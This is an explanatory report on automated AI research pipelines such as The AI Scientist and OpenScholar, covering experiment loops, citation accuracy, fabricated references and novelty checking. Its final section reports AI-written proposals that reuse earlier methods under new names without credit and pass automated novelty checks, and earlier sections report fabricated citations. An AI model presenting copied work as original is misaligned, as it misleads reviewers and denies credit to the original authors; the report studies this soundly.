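# Automated research pipelines: what their papers show about original contribution

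## What an automated research pipeline does and who decides what

An automated research pipeline is an AI system that carries a study from reading the literature to a finished paper with little or no human help. The best documented one, The AI Scientist, works in machine learning, where a computer can run the whole experiment. It proposes an idea, searches for earlier work, writes and runs code, plots the results, writes the paper and then scores it. Other pipelines follow much the same steps and produce many papers. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that the system FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours and that a paper from The AI Scientist costs roughly $15.

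A research pipeline is built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage, and so can write prose and code on request. By itself, the model only returns text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools such as search, a code interpreter and a file store, and runs it in a loop where the outcome of each step feeds into the next. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) define agents similarly in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. The scaffold is everything that people put around the model to make it an agent: the instructions, the tools and the control code that fixes the order of the steps. Anything clever that a pipeline does may therefore come from the model or from the scaffold that people wrote.

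The goal of automating research is older than language models. *The Automation of Science* (2009) presented Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own laboratory equipment. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version of the system of that name, which started from a program that people supplied. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the system with university partners, later let it start from a broad topic, and *Nature* published the full account in March 2026.

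### One paper through The AI Scientist

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four phases: ideas, experiments, write-up and review. The preprint, which has the same title but lists the authors in a different order (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), adds a long supplement with prompts, idea files and code. The supplement contains enough to follow one paper from beginning to end, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", which human reviewers later scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop.

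The run began with a description of that workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects failures and negative results in deep learning. The scaffold gives the model this description and the idea archive, a list of every proposal it has already made, and prompts it for a different one. The model's instructions require at least one search of Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, before it settles on a proposal, and it revises the draft over several rounds using what it finds. The final idea is a structured file with a title, a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, experiments and risks.

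The file for this paper starts from a known weakness of neural networks, which often fail on new combinations of parts they have already learned. Researchers call the missing ability compositional generalisation. The proposal was to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, that penalises the network when its internal representations depart from "expected compositional structures". The planned tests covered two synthetic language benchmarks, machine translation and turning questions into formal queries.

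The experiments are organized as a tree search. Each node is one attempt and holds a script, the plan behind it, any error message, the measurements, the plots and comments on them. A model writes the plan and the Python script, and the scaffold immediately runs the script for up to an hour. If the script crashes, or if a model that can read images finds fault with the plots, the scaffold marks the node as buggy. The scaffold then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node for the model to repair. Otherwise, another language model chooses a working node for the model to improve, based on the measured performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots.

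Four stages follow one another, each with its own tree:

1. A preliminary investigation, which ends once a basic prototype runs.
2. Tuning of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that people or programs fix before training starts. It ends when the training curves settle and the code has run on at least two datasets.
3. The research plan itself, which continues until the computing budget runs out.
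4. Ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to measure what it contributes, again until the budget runs out.

At the end of a stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next tree starts from that node. The supplement gives a different condition for leaving stage 2. The code must beat the baseline (the existing method a new one is compared with) on metrics that the language model itself defined just after it formed the idea. Under either rule, the system makes dozens of choices about what to pursue before a person needs to look. It also repeats experiments with different random seeds so that the paper can report a mean and standard deviation.

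What came out of this for the paper on compositional regularisation was much narrower than the plan. The code trains a small LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on arithmetic expressions such as 3+5. It adds the penalty as follows, where eₜ is the embedding of the symbol at position t (the list of numbers by which the network represents that symbol) and λ sets the strength of the penalty:

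L = L(task) + λ · mean[(eₜ₊₁ − eₜ)²]

For 3+5, the penalty draws the representations of "3", "+" and "5" towards each other. It is far from obvious why this should help a network combine parts in new ways, and when Yamada and colleagues reviewed the paper themselves, they named the lack of a justification as its main weakness. The penalty did not improve generalisation and sometimes made it worse. That was no obstacle at this workshop, where negative and inconclusive findings were valid contributions, according to the model's instructions for the write-up.

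A language model summarizes the record of the experiments, and another model turns this summary, the plots and the original idea into a manuscript. The system searches Semantic Scholar over 20 rounds for work to cite and writes a reason for each citation. A model that reads images checks the figures against their captions, and the system revises the text several times. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15. Despite the searches, the paper made an elementary mistake by crediting the LSTM to Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

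The Automated Reviewer comes last. It is an AI system that scores a paper as a conference referee would. It writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, then merges them into one verdict in the role of a senior referee. It receives only the manuscript, not the artefacts (the code, data, logs and plans behind the paper), and it runs no literature search.

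When Yamada and colleagues read the experiment's code, they found that it drew the training and test expressions at random from the same small set and never removed duplicates. They regenerated the data with the digits 1 to 9, two operators, 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples, and reported that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The overlap was probably far larger. There are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 such expressions, and 1,000 random draws miss any given one with a probability of (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Almost every test question should therefore have been in the training data already, although the experiment was meant to test new combinations. The lower figure may have come from counting the different expressions in the test set, since 200 draws contain about 115 of them, and 115 divided by 200 is 57%.

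The system behind this paper used models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may well avoid these particular errors. The way the pipeline divides work among its steps will stay relevant longer, because it determines which errors each step can catch.

### Three decisions that people may keep

The word "autonomous" is fair in the sense that no human changed anything in the three papers the team sent to the workshop. But it applies only to the work between the prompt and the finished manuscript. People may still choose the research area, the specific question, and which outputs to share.

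People chose the research area in all the cases described here, but they gave very different amounts of guidance. For two of the papers, Lu and colleagues gave the system little more than the workshop's theme. For a third, on detecting crop pests, they rewrote the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture, finance and public health, and picked suitable datasets by hand. Adam needed more preparation still. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped to build the logical model of yeast metabolism that the robot reasoned from, and designed the basic format of the robot's experiments. At the other extreme, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a statement of scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, along with access to papers and computing tools and a standing instruction to make correct, useful progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas.

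It is harder to say who decided the specific question, because The AI Scientist wrote all the questions in its workshop papers but people chose which ones to pursue. They took two ideas from a pool of 25, and one from a pool of 136 because it fitted the pest dataset. They looked for ideas that matched the workshop's call for papers and that current models could realistically carry out. These choices took judgement, if of a modest kind, and Yamada and colleagues thought the system lacked it. They write that it has no "taste", meaning the intuition for telling a bug from a discovery and for seeing which direction is worth the effort.

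A case in mathematics shows the opposite arrangement, in which a person left every mathematical choice to the model. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount Anthropic's August 2026 report that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty further agents. It did not prove the hypothesis in that run, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, where the best earlier result was about 42%. The staff member chose the problem, but this took no insight because every number theorist already knew of it. Whether choosing a question counts as a contribution depends on how hard it was to see that the question was worth choosing.

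People also chose which outputs to submit. For the paper on compositional regularisation, they picked one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups. Across all three submissions, there were 30 attempts and 37 write-ups. The team rejected attempts whose code failed or did not test the stated hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. Lu and colleagues argue that this filtering only saved money, because without it the pipeline would have produced the same three papers along with others.

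A paper selected from a system's output shows that the system can produce such a paper. It does not show how often the system does so, or whether the system could have identified its own best work. A reader who sees only the selected paper benefits unknowingly from the checks that somebody made while choosing it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave up this decision almost entirely and released their agents' output unedited as it stood on 25 September 2026. They had checked part of it and found no major scientific error, and a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof, had confirmed several results. But they estimated that a full review would take them months, and they did not claim that everything in the collection was correct or new. Because they did not select the results, readers have to work out which ones matter.

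### What counts as a frontier contribution

A frontier contribution is a result that is new to its field, correct, and important enough to change what specialists believe or do. Results that meet only two of these conditions are easy to produce, but they do not qualify.

A result can be new and correct but trivial. One printed idea archive from The AI Scientist contains a plan to train sixteen networks, combining four depths with four widths, on simple arithmetic and record the step at which each begins to generalise. Those sixteen numbers would be new if nobody had published them for the given task, and with careful code they would be correct. But unless they revealed an unexpected pattern, hardly any specialist would do anything differently after reading them.

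A result can be important and correct but already partly known. Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about which genes encode 13 "orphan" enzymes, which are known to exist in yeast but have no identified gene. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that detailed literature searches later found evidence for six of these conclusions. This evidence supports Adam's conclusions but makes it less clear how much of the finding was new.

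A result can also be new and important but wrong. As in its successes, Adam matched a gene, YIL033C, to an orphan enzyme, glutaminase. Experiments with 11 nutrients agreed with the prediction. But Sparkes and colleagues explain that the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same pattern of growth. They call Adam's conclusion incorrect, though they allow that the gene may do both jobs. Adam's model of yeast did not include this kind of regulation, so agreement between its hypothesis, experiments and statistics could not have revealed the alternative.

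Someone who has only the finished paper cannot test any of this directly. They can judge only the paper's surface quality: its prose, citations, structure and apparent consistency. If the paper is well made, they may be tempted to infer that it probably contains a frontier contribution. They may also be tempted to infer that the person who submitted it must have had an original insight, meaning a non-obvious judgement of their own without which the contribution would not have been made.

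Both habits were reasonable when papers took a lot of work to produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that peer review, hiring and publication counts all assume that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has checked it, and that neither assumption holds when agents do the work. Either inference can also fail without the other. The theorem about the Riemann zeros was a large advance, but the person who asked for it contributed only the name of a famous problem. For the workshop papers, people used real judgement to select three manuscripts from dozens, but they concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

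## Literature synthesis and citation coverage

Citations are among the few parts of a paper that a reader can check without rerunning the study, because the reader can look up whether the cited works exist. They come from literature synthesis, the step in which a research pipeline finds published work, selects from it and combines it into an account of what is known. Mistakes at this step affect later ones. Kong and colleagues point out that if the search misses a competing method, that method will also be missing from the idea, the write-up and the later reply to reviewers, and nothing will signal the gap.

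OpenScholar answers questions about the scientific literature and does not run experiments. It is a good system for following the steps because its developers released the model, the search index and the data. Asai, He and colleagues presented it in *OpenScholar* (2024), and *Nature* published the final version in February 2026.

### From a question to a cited answer

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words each. Academic search engines handle long questions poorly, so a language model turns the question into short keyword queries. For each query, Semantic Scholar returns ten papers, with the most cited first. Keyword search is good at finding papers that use the query's words, but it easily misses papers that describe the same thing in other words.

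Retrieval by embedding is meant to fill that gap. An embedding here is a list of numbers that represents a whole passage, and a model learns to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. OpenScholar embeds all its passages in advance, then embeds the question and takes the 100 nearest passages. A web search limited to academic sites adds a few more papers.

By now the system may hold up to a thousand passages, many of them useless. A second model, the re-ranker, reads the question and one passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. The system keeps at most three passages from any one paper, gives extra weight to papers with many citations, and hands the top ten passages to the language model that writes the answer. When Asai and colleagues removed the re-ranker from the version built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the score for citation accuracy fell from 39.5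 to 22.9 out of 100.

OpenScholar does not follow citations from one paper to the next, though its developers name this as a likely improvement. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, measured how much following citations can add. For 250 computer science papers, they counted how many of each paper's references a search could recover. Plain keyword search never recovered much more than 15%, even with 100,000 candidates. When the system also searched the bibliographies of the papers it found, it recovered more than 80%, but only in a list of 10,000 candidates. The best version had 22% of the references in its top 100. The test was also easier than a search at the start of a study, because the system could use the full text of the finished paper, while a pipeline at that stage has only an idea.

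Some systems extract claims from each source before they write anything. DeepSurvey, described by Kong and colleagues, collects key points from the full texts and restricts which citations the draft may attach to them. Extracted claims are also commonly organized in a comparison table, where the system has to choose the columns and fill them in for every paper. OpenScholar skips extraction and writes directly from the source passages.

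Its model drafts an answer in which each citation points to a retrieved passage, then writes up to three comments on the draft. If a comment identifies missing content, the model writes a new search query and uses the results to revise the draft. Finally, it checks that the passages support every statement that needs a citation, and adds missing citations. This last check is limited because the model is judging its own work and looks for a source for an uncited sentence only after writing it.

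Even so, the design nearly eliminates invented citations. When Asai and colleagues asked models to answer from memory and list their sources, about 79% of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science and 95% of those it cited in biomedicine did not exist. The smaller version of OpenScholar, which can cite only papers it has retrieved, invented none.

Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in their own fields, spending nearly an hour on each, and 16 experts compared these with machine-written answers. The experts preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answers in 70% of comparisons, the smaller OpenScholar in 51%, and GPT-4o without retrieval in 32%. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have swayed the experts. But when the OpenScholar researchers cut 50 of its answers to roughly the length of the human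 ones, experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases.

When experts explained a preference, they most often mentioned coverage. Only 9% of the explanations analysed concerned citations, and Asai and colleagues concede that the judges may have focused more on the writing than on whether the facts and citations were right. The comparison is good evidence that the system can produce a more useful overview than a junior specialist writes in an hour. It did not test whether any answer contained an idea new to the field. According to Nature Asia's press release *Computer science* (2026), the developers stress that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

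### Four meanings of "well cited"

Calling a paper "well cited" can mean any of four things, and software can check some of them much better than others.

| Meaning | What a check needs | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reference exists | Databases of published work | Mostly, but a person has to clear the false alarms |
| The reference supports the sentence | The right passage from the source | Largely, once it has that passage |
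| The list is complete | A list of all relevant work | Only against a list that somebody has drawn up |
| The synthesis says something that none of the sources says | The sources and a knowledge of the field | It can flag such a statement but cannot reliably tell an insight from a mistake |

A system can cite only real papers and still support its claims poorly. The smaller OpenScholar invented no references, yet it scored only 47.9 out of 100 for citation accuracy on the computer science questions. Asai and colleagues think their measure is somewhat too strict, because a sentence without a citation often relies on the citation in a neighboring sentence.

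The usual measures are called recall and precision, and each name has two quite different uses. When the subject is completeness, they compare the reference list with a list of relevant works:

- recall = relevant works cited ÷ all relevant works
- precision = relevant works cited ÷ all works cited

Recall in this sense is what this report calls citation coverage. When the subject is support, the same names refer to individual claims:

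- citation recall = claims that their citations support ÷ all claims that need a citation
- citation precision = citations that help to support their claim ÷ all citations

*DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written surveys of a field, uses the claim-based versions of recall and precision. A citation earns credit only if all the claim's citations together support the claim, and if it either supports the claim alone or the other citations would not support the claim without it. Researchers often combine recall and precision into one number, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

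Even the claim-based definition of citation recall varies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that AutoSurvey, an early system for writing surveys, counts only sentences that already have a citation. If a draft makes ten claims that need support, gives citations for eight, and the citations hold up for six, its citation recall is 60% by the definition in *DeepSurvey-Bench* and 75% by AutoSurvey's. Neither number measures how much of the relevant literature the draft cites.

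A machine-written survey can also cover the right themes in good order, and score well for content, but leave out details that readers need. SurveyBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can answer quiz questions about a topic using only passages from such a survey. Zhang and colleagues report that the system DeepResearch scored 4.42 out of 5 for content but 1.97 out of 10 on the topic-specific questions. Another system, LLM×MapReduce-V2, scored lower for content (4.20) but higher on the questions (3.19).

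None of this measures whether a synthesis says something new. Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations into five levels, from surface plausibility up to scientific contribution, and present the top level as a direction for future work. Claim-based recall even discourages new conclusions. If a model combines two sources and draws a conclusion that goes beyond both, a checker that looks for the conclusion in the sources will mark it as unsupported, just as it would a mistake. A system tuned to maximise this score therefore learns to stay close to its sources, which suits a literature review but does not help it find new ideas.

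### An invented case: 90% coverage and the wrong paper missing

Suppose a pipeline writes a paper on whether small language models retain rare facts better when those facts are repeated at the end of training. A panel of specialists agrees that 50 earlier works are relevant. The paper cites 45 of them, along with 15 others, so its coverage is 90% and its precision is 75%. All 60 references exist, and each supports the sentence that cites it. By the usual standards, the bibliography is excellent.

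One of the five missing works is an older speech recognition paper that reports thorough tests of the same procedure under the name "tail rehearsal". The benefit disappeared within a few hundred training steps. Because this result had already settled the question, the pipeline's experiment is at best a replication, and its claim to be the first of its kind is false. Adding the other four missing works would raise coverage to 98% without fixing either problem. A paper that cited only 30 of the 50 works, including this one, would have lower coverage, but its author would have known to ask a different question.

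If the five omissions were random, there would be a 10% chance that they included the decisive paper. But a search is most likely to miss papers that use different vocabulary, belong to a neighbouring field or have few citations, and these are the same papers in which specialists can overlook an answer. OpenScholar's preference for highly cited papers is reasonable for a general overview, but it would make missing the decisive paper more likely.

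In practice, nobody has the panel's list of 50. Benchmarks usually use the references that human authors chose instead, but Sahu and colleagues found these to be an unreliable standard. A language model rated only 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant to the topic, compared with 86 to 88% for the best automated lists of the same length. The human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a direct co-author.

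This does not make the automated lists better overall. The judge and the ranking systems both compared the paper with a candidate's title and abstract, so the test favoured the kind of similarity the systems were built to find. People also cite works for good reasons that have little to do with the topic, such as crediting the inventor of a tool. Still, covering 90% of a human bibliography mainly shows agreement with that author's citation habits.

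### Fabricated and misused references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how many fabricated references have entered the literature, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and counted those whose titles they could not find in large scholarly databases. Some references had failed such checks before language models were common, because of misprints or obscure sources, so they subtracted that earlier rate and treated only the excess as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the journal articles of PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, a server mainly for social science and law. They estimate that four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

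The method estimates a rate and cannot show whether any single reference is fabricated, but audits that check references one by one show the same rise. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports 20 affected papers at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

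Most affected papers contain only a few such references among many real ones, which makes them hard to notice. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Journals also catch few of them. Zhao and colleagues compared preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions and found that 85% of those references were still there.

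Current tools for checking whether references exist raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, of which 33 were fabricated or faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 bad ones. Simply asking a language model is worse. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models averaged 38% accuracy at telling valid from invalid references, where guessing would give 50%.

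Errors made by citation-checking tools can outnumber the fabricated references they are meant to detect. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI surveys were untraceable. Most of that figure came from faulty extraction of the references, and the corrected fabrication rate is about 0.14%.

Real references that do not support the sentence citing them are a much older problem than fabricated ones and, on present evidence, a larger one. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations. They found that 16.9% misstated the source in some way and 8.0% seriously, with no improvement since the 1980s. The serious errors are roughly 30 times as common as fabricated references in PubMed Central. The two studies count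 different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but an audit that checks only whether references exist will miss most of the errors.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. One paper reported using three focus groups because published studies recommended that number. The study it cited had only counted how many groups other researchers used, without recommending a number. The researchers who did that count later checked 205 articles that cited their study and found the same kind of error in about half.

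Liu and colleagues also tested whether current language models can catch such errors. They gave eight models 1,453 citations, each with the passage meant to support it. When the models could reason first, they told correct from incorrect citations with an average F1 between about 0.92 and 0.97. The exact level is doubtful, because the separate scores for correct citations, 0.78 to 0.86, are too low to be consistent with the highest averages. The models did much worse at naming the type of error, with F1 between 0.47 and 0.60, and had particular trouble with claims slightly broader or narrower than the source.

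The test was easier than real checking because people had created most of the errors by altering correct sentences, and the models did not have to find the relevant passage themselves. Still, it is becoming practical for a pipeline to routinely check whether each cited source supports the claim, and there is little excuse for skipping this step.

Such checks make a paper more reliable. Readers can trace its claims, later studies inherit fewer errors, and credit goes to the right people. But correcting citations does not change the paper's question, method or result. The AI Scientist's workshop paper credited the LSTM to the wrong authors, and fixing that reference would not have made its penalty term a better idea. Likewise, a proof can be new and correct even if its bibliography is full of errors. Adding missing references cannot make a contribution original either, though it may uncover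 earlier work that shows the contribution is not new, as in the invented case.

### What very broad reading could add

The best argument for a closer tie between literature synthesis and originality is that a person can read only a small part of the literature. *Automating the practice of science* contrasts the few hundred articles a human reviewer can take in with the thousands or millions, in many languages, that a language model can process. One field may have shown that A affects B, and another that B affects C, without any specialist having read both. A system that reads both could propose that A affects C. That link would be new even though every citation behind it would be to known work. Finding such connections is an established line of research called literature-based discovery.

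The evidence above gives some support for this. Experts valued coverage most in OpenScholar's answers, and the automated lists that Sahu and colleagues tested relied less on an author's own circle. Machine reading has its own bias, though. Zhao and colleagues found signs that even the genuine citations in papers with fabricated ones favour authors who are already prominent.

The larger obstacle is that a system may read very little of what it searches. OpenScholar searches 234 million passages, but the model that writes the first draft receives only ten. The re-ranker scores each passage separately, so one that matters only in combination with another may never reach that model. For example, a paper on B may seem irrelevant to a question about A and C, even if B connects them. Kong and colleagues also report that systems are often poor at finding papers by their relation to one another, the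 skill this kind of discovery needs most.

Newer systems can partly overcome this limitation. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a successor to OpenScholar that searches in several steps, so what it finds about A can prompt a search for B. This makes it more likely to find unexpected links, and the argument from breadth gets stronger as such systems improve. But a proposed link is still only a hypothesis. It may be false, trivial, or already known to people who never wrote it down, and even a flawless bibliography can't rule out these possibilities.

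## Finding research gaps and checking novelty

A research gap is a question worth answering that the published literature has not answered. A search can show that a collection of papers doesn't answer a question, but someone still has to judge whether the question is worth answering.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, distinguish gaps from research questions and ideas. A gap is a missing piece, such as an untested assumption or an unresolved disagreement. A research question asks about the gap without specifying a method, and an idea is a proposed way to answer the question. Novelty checks mostly assess ideas, so a pipeline can pass its own check by proposing a new way to answer a question that doesn't need answering.

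### Where pipelines look

The simplest method is to have a language model extract the limitations and plans for future work that many papers list at the end. Salem, White and Bada (2025), in *GAPMAP*, tested this on biomedical papers and concluded that language models are good at finding both explicit gaps, which authors state, and implicit ones, which readers have to infer. A stated limitation is at least evidence that a specialist noticed something missing. But someone may have filled the gap since, and authors also use these passages to mention work they did not think worth doing.

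A pipeline can also arrange the literature in a grid, with methods on one side and problems on the other, and look for empty cells. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that works roughly this way. Its agent lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later and describes what each one allows people to do. It then looks for fields outside computer science where someone could not make a judgement because they lacked that ability, and writes at least twelve questions. A grid easily produces many candidates, but with fifty methods and fifty problems, most of the 2,500 cells will be empty for reasons unrelated to opportunity.

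A system can detect contradictions by reducing each finding to a common form, such as treatment, patients, outcome and direction of effect, and then looking for findings that differ only in direction. If one trial reports that a drug helps and another reports that it does not, either one of them is wrong or the trials differ in something that matters, such as the dose. There is something to find out in both cases, which isn't always true of an empty cell. But many contradictions are only apparent, because one study was too small to detect the effect.

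The remaining method, literature-based discovery, began with a case from 1986 that people still use to test new systems.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers constrict in the cold and cut off the blood supply. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, had no new data on the syndrome, but he proposed from published articles that fish oil might help patients. According to *EpiphaNet*, a search for Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Other articles, which never mentioned Raynaud's, reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Swanson reasoned that fish oil (A) changes the blood (B) in a way that might relieve Raynaud's (C).

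Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on the fish oil side of the argument with 34 on the Raynaud's side. The two groups had virtually no references to each other, and later articles did not tend to cite them together. Following citations, which greatly improves ordinary literature searches, would therefore not have led from one group to the other. Swanson had found the link by trial and error and suspected that such links were especially hard to search for.

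In the clinical trial that followed, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack in a cold test rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the test no longer brought on an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil and 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of 5 in 11 with 1 in 9, but Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for such small groups, gives about 0.16. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reasonably cited an early report of the trial as support for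 the method, though the support is modest.

Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007), in *Literature-Related Discovery*, argue that Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil and Raynaud's was essentially in print already. Woodcock, Smith and colleagues (1984), in *Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease*, had reported a controlled trial in which fish oil lowered blood viscosity in patients with diseased arteries, and suggested that this could matter for treatment. Many hospitals list Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease too. Kostoff and colleagues blame poor indexing and searches without synonyms for the hypothesis's apparent absence from the literature, and call Swanson's finding "an incremental discovery at best".

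Their objection shows that the step was small, but not that anyone had already taken it. Woodcock and colleagues studied a different disorder, and a doctor could not have learned from their trial that fish oil would help in primary Raynaud's but not in secondary. Whether an idea counts as new depends on how broadly the person checking describes it. By 1986, "fish oil for poor circulation" was an old idea, but "fish oil for Raynaud's" was new.

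The case also shows that a link alone is weak evidence for a hypothesis. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's and ranked the results by the number of shared connections. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. Magnesium for migraine, another of Swanson's proposals, ranked 166th on the migraine list. When a system produces the right hypothesis along with a thousand others, most of the work is still left to the person who has to choose among them.

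### Why a cell may be empty

In a 1985 grid of treatments and circulatory disorders, the cell for fish oil and Raynaud's would be empty. It would look the same under several explanations, only one of which would make it a research gap.

A cell may be empty because nobody has thought of the question. Swanson took this view, and it is plausible whenever two groups of specialists read different journals. If so, the cell is a research gap, provided that the answer would also be useful.

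Kostoff and colleagues point out that two literatures may be separate because connecting them has little value. If a cheap drug had already cured Raynaud's, few people would have cared whether twelve capsules of fish oil a day delayed an attack by 15 minutes. Current models often identify gaps of little value. The experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues found many generated questions narrow or tied too closely to a single background paper.

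A research gap may exist because nobody could do the study. The 1989 trial was feasible because it needed only 32 patients and 17 weeks. A trial of whether eating fish from childhood prevents Raynaud's would have to control what people eat for decades, so that gap may remain however important the answer is. But such obstacles can be temporary. Fujimura's system deliberately starts from recent technologies because they make some old questions newly answerable.

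Somebody may also have already done the work. It may be in print under another name, as Kostoff and colleagues argue about peripheral vascular disease, or it may have failed and never been published. If a hospital had tried fish oil on six Raynaud's patients in 1982, seen no effect and not published the result, the literature would have looked the same. Dickersin (1990), writing about publication bias in medicine, called it difficult, "even impossible", to learn of every study undertaken in a field.

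Counting articles cannot separate these explanations, because the count is zero in every case. Checking whether the answer matters requires naming a decision it would change. Checking feasibility usually takes a small trial run. Finding renamed work requires searching by what a method does instead of what it is called. The best source on unpublished failures is often a person who has worked in the field for years, and a pipeline that reads only published papers has no access to that person's knowledge.

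### What a novelty check can establish

A novelty check is a search for earlier work that already contains a proposed idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe a typical one, from a system by Si and colleagues (2024):

1. A language model writes a query about the idea, and Semantic Scholar returns papers. The model uses these to write the next query, until it has 100 papers or has searched ten times.
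2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the top ten.
3. It compares the idea with each of the ten separately and decides whether the two are substantially the same.
4. If it finds a match, the system discards the idea. Otherwise the idea passes as new.

In Si and colleagues' system, this removed only about 1% of the proposals.

When a novelty check finds a match, anyone can read the earlier paper to check whether the idea is old. A result of no match can't be confirmed this way. The idea may be new, but an earlier paper may also use different words, be missing from the database, rank just below the results the model reads, or have an abstract that omits the relevant detail. An idea that combines two earlier papers can also pass, because the model compares it with one paper at a time and neither contains the whole idea.

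A better search lowers the risk without removing it. Let o be the share of proposed ideas that are old and d the probability that the check catches an old one. If the check raises no false alarms, then

share of old ideas among those that pass = o(1 − d) ÷ (1 − o·d)

Suppose 30 of every 100 ideas are old and the novelty check catches half of them. Then 15 of the 85 ideas that pass are old, or about 18%. If the check catches 90% of the old ideas, 3 of the 73 that pass are old, or about 4%. The share reaches zero only if the check catches every old idea, which no search of the published literature can guarantee.

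### Old ideas that passed

Gupta and Pruthi studied how many AI-written research ideas come from existing work without credit. They had 13 experts in language technology review 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 36 of these as new proposals, using Si and colleagues' code, on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that developers had already made public, including ten papers from the first version of The AI Scientist. The experts had to assume that each document copied something, look for the source, and score the overlap from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier works.

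The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5, and only two a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Five of the 14 public examples were among the confirmed cases. Every document with a 5 had passed an automated check.

One of the proposals described a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It matched a 2023 paper step by step but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had read the same proposal without noticing, probably because they were asked to rate its novelty, not to look for a source.

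With only 50 documents, sampling error alone means the 24% could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Telling experts to expect copying may have raised their scores, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. The most important limitation is that the study did not put human-written proposals through the same search. Human researchers also reinvent and rename things, so the study cannot show that AI does it more often. It does show that an idea can seem new to a reader and pass an automated check even when it isn't new.

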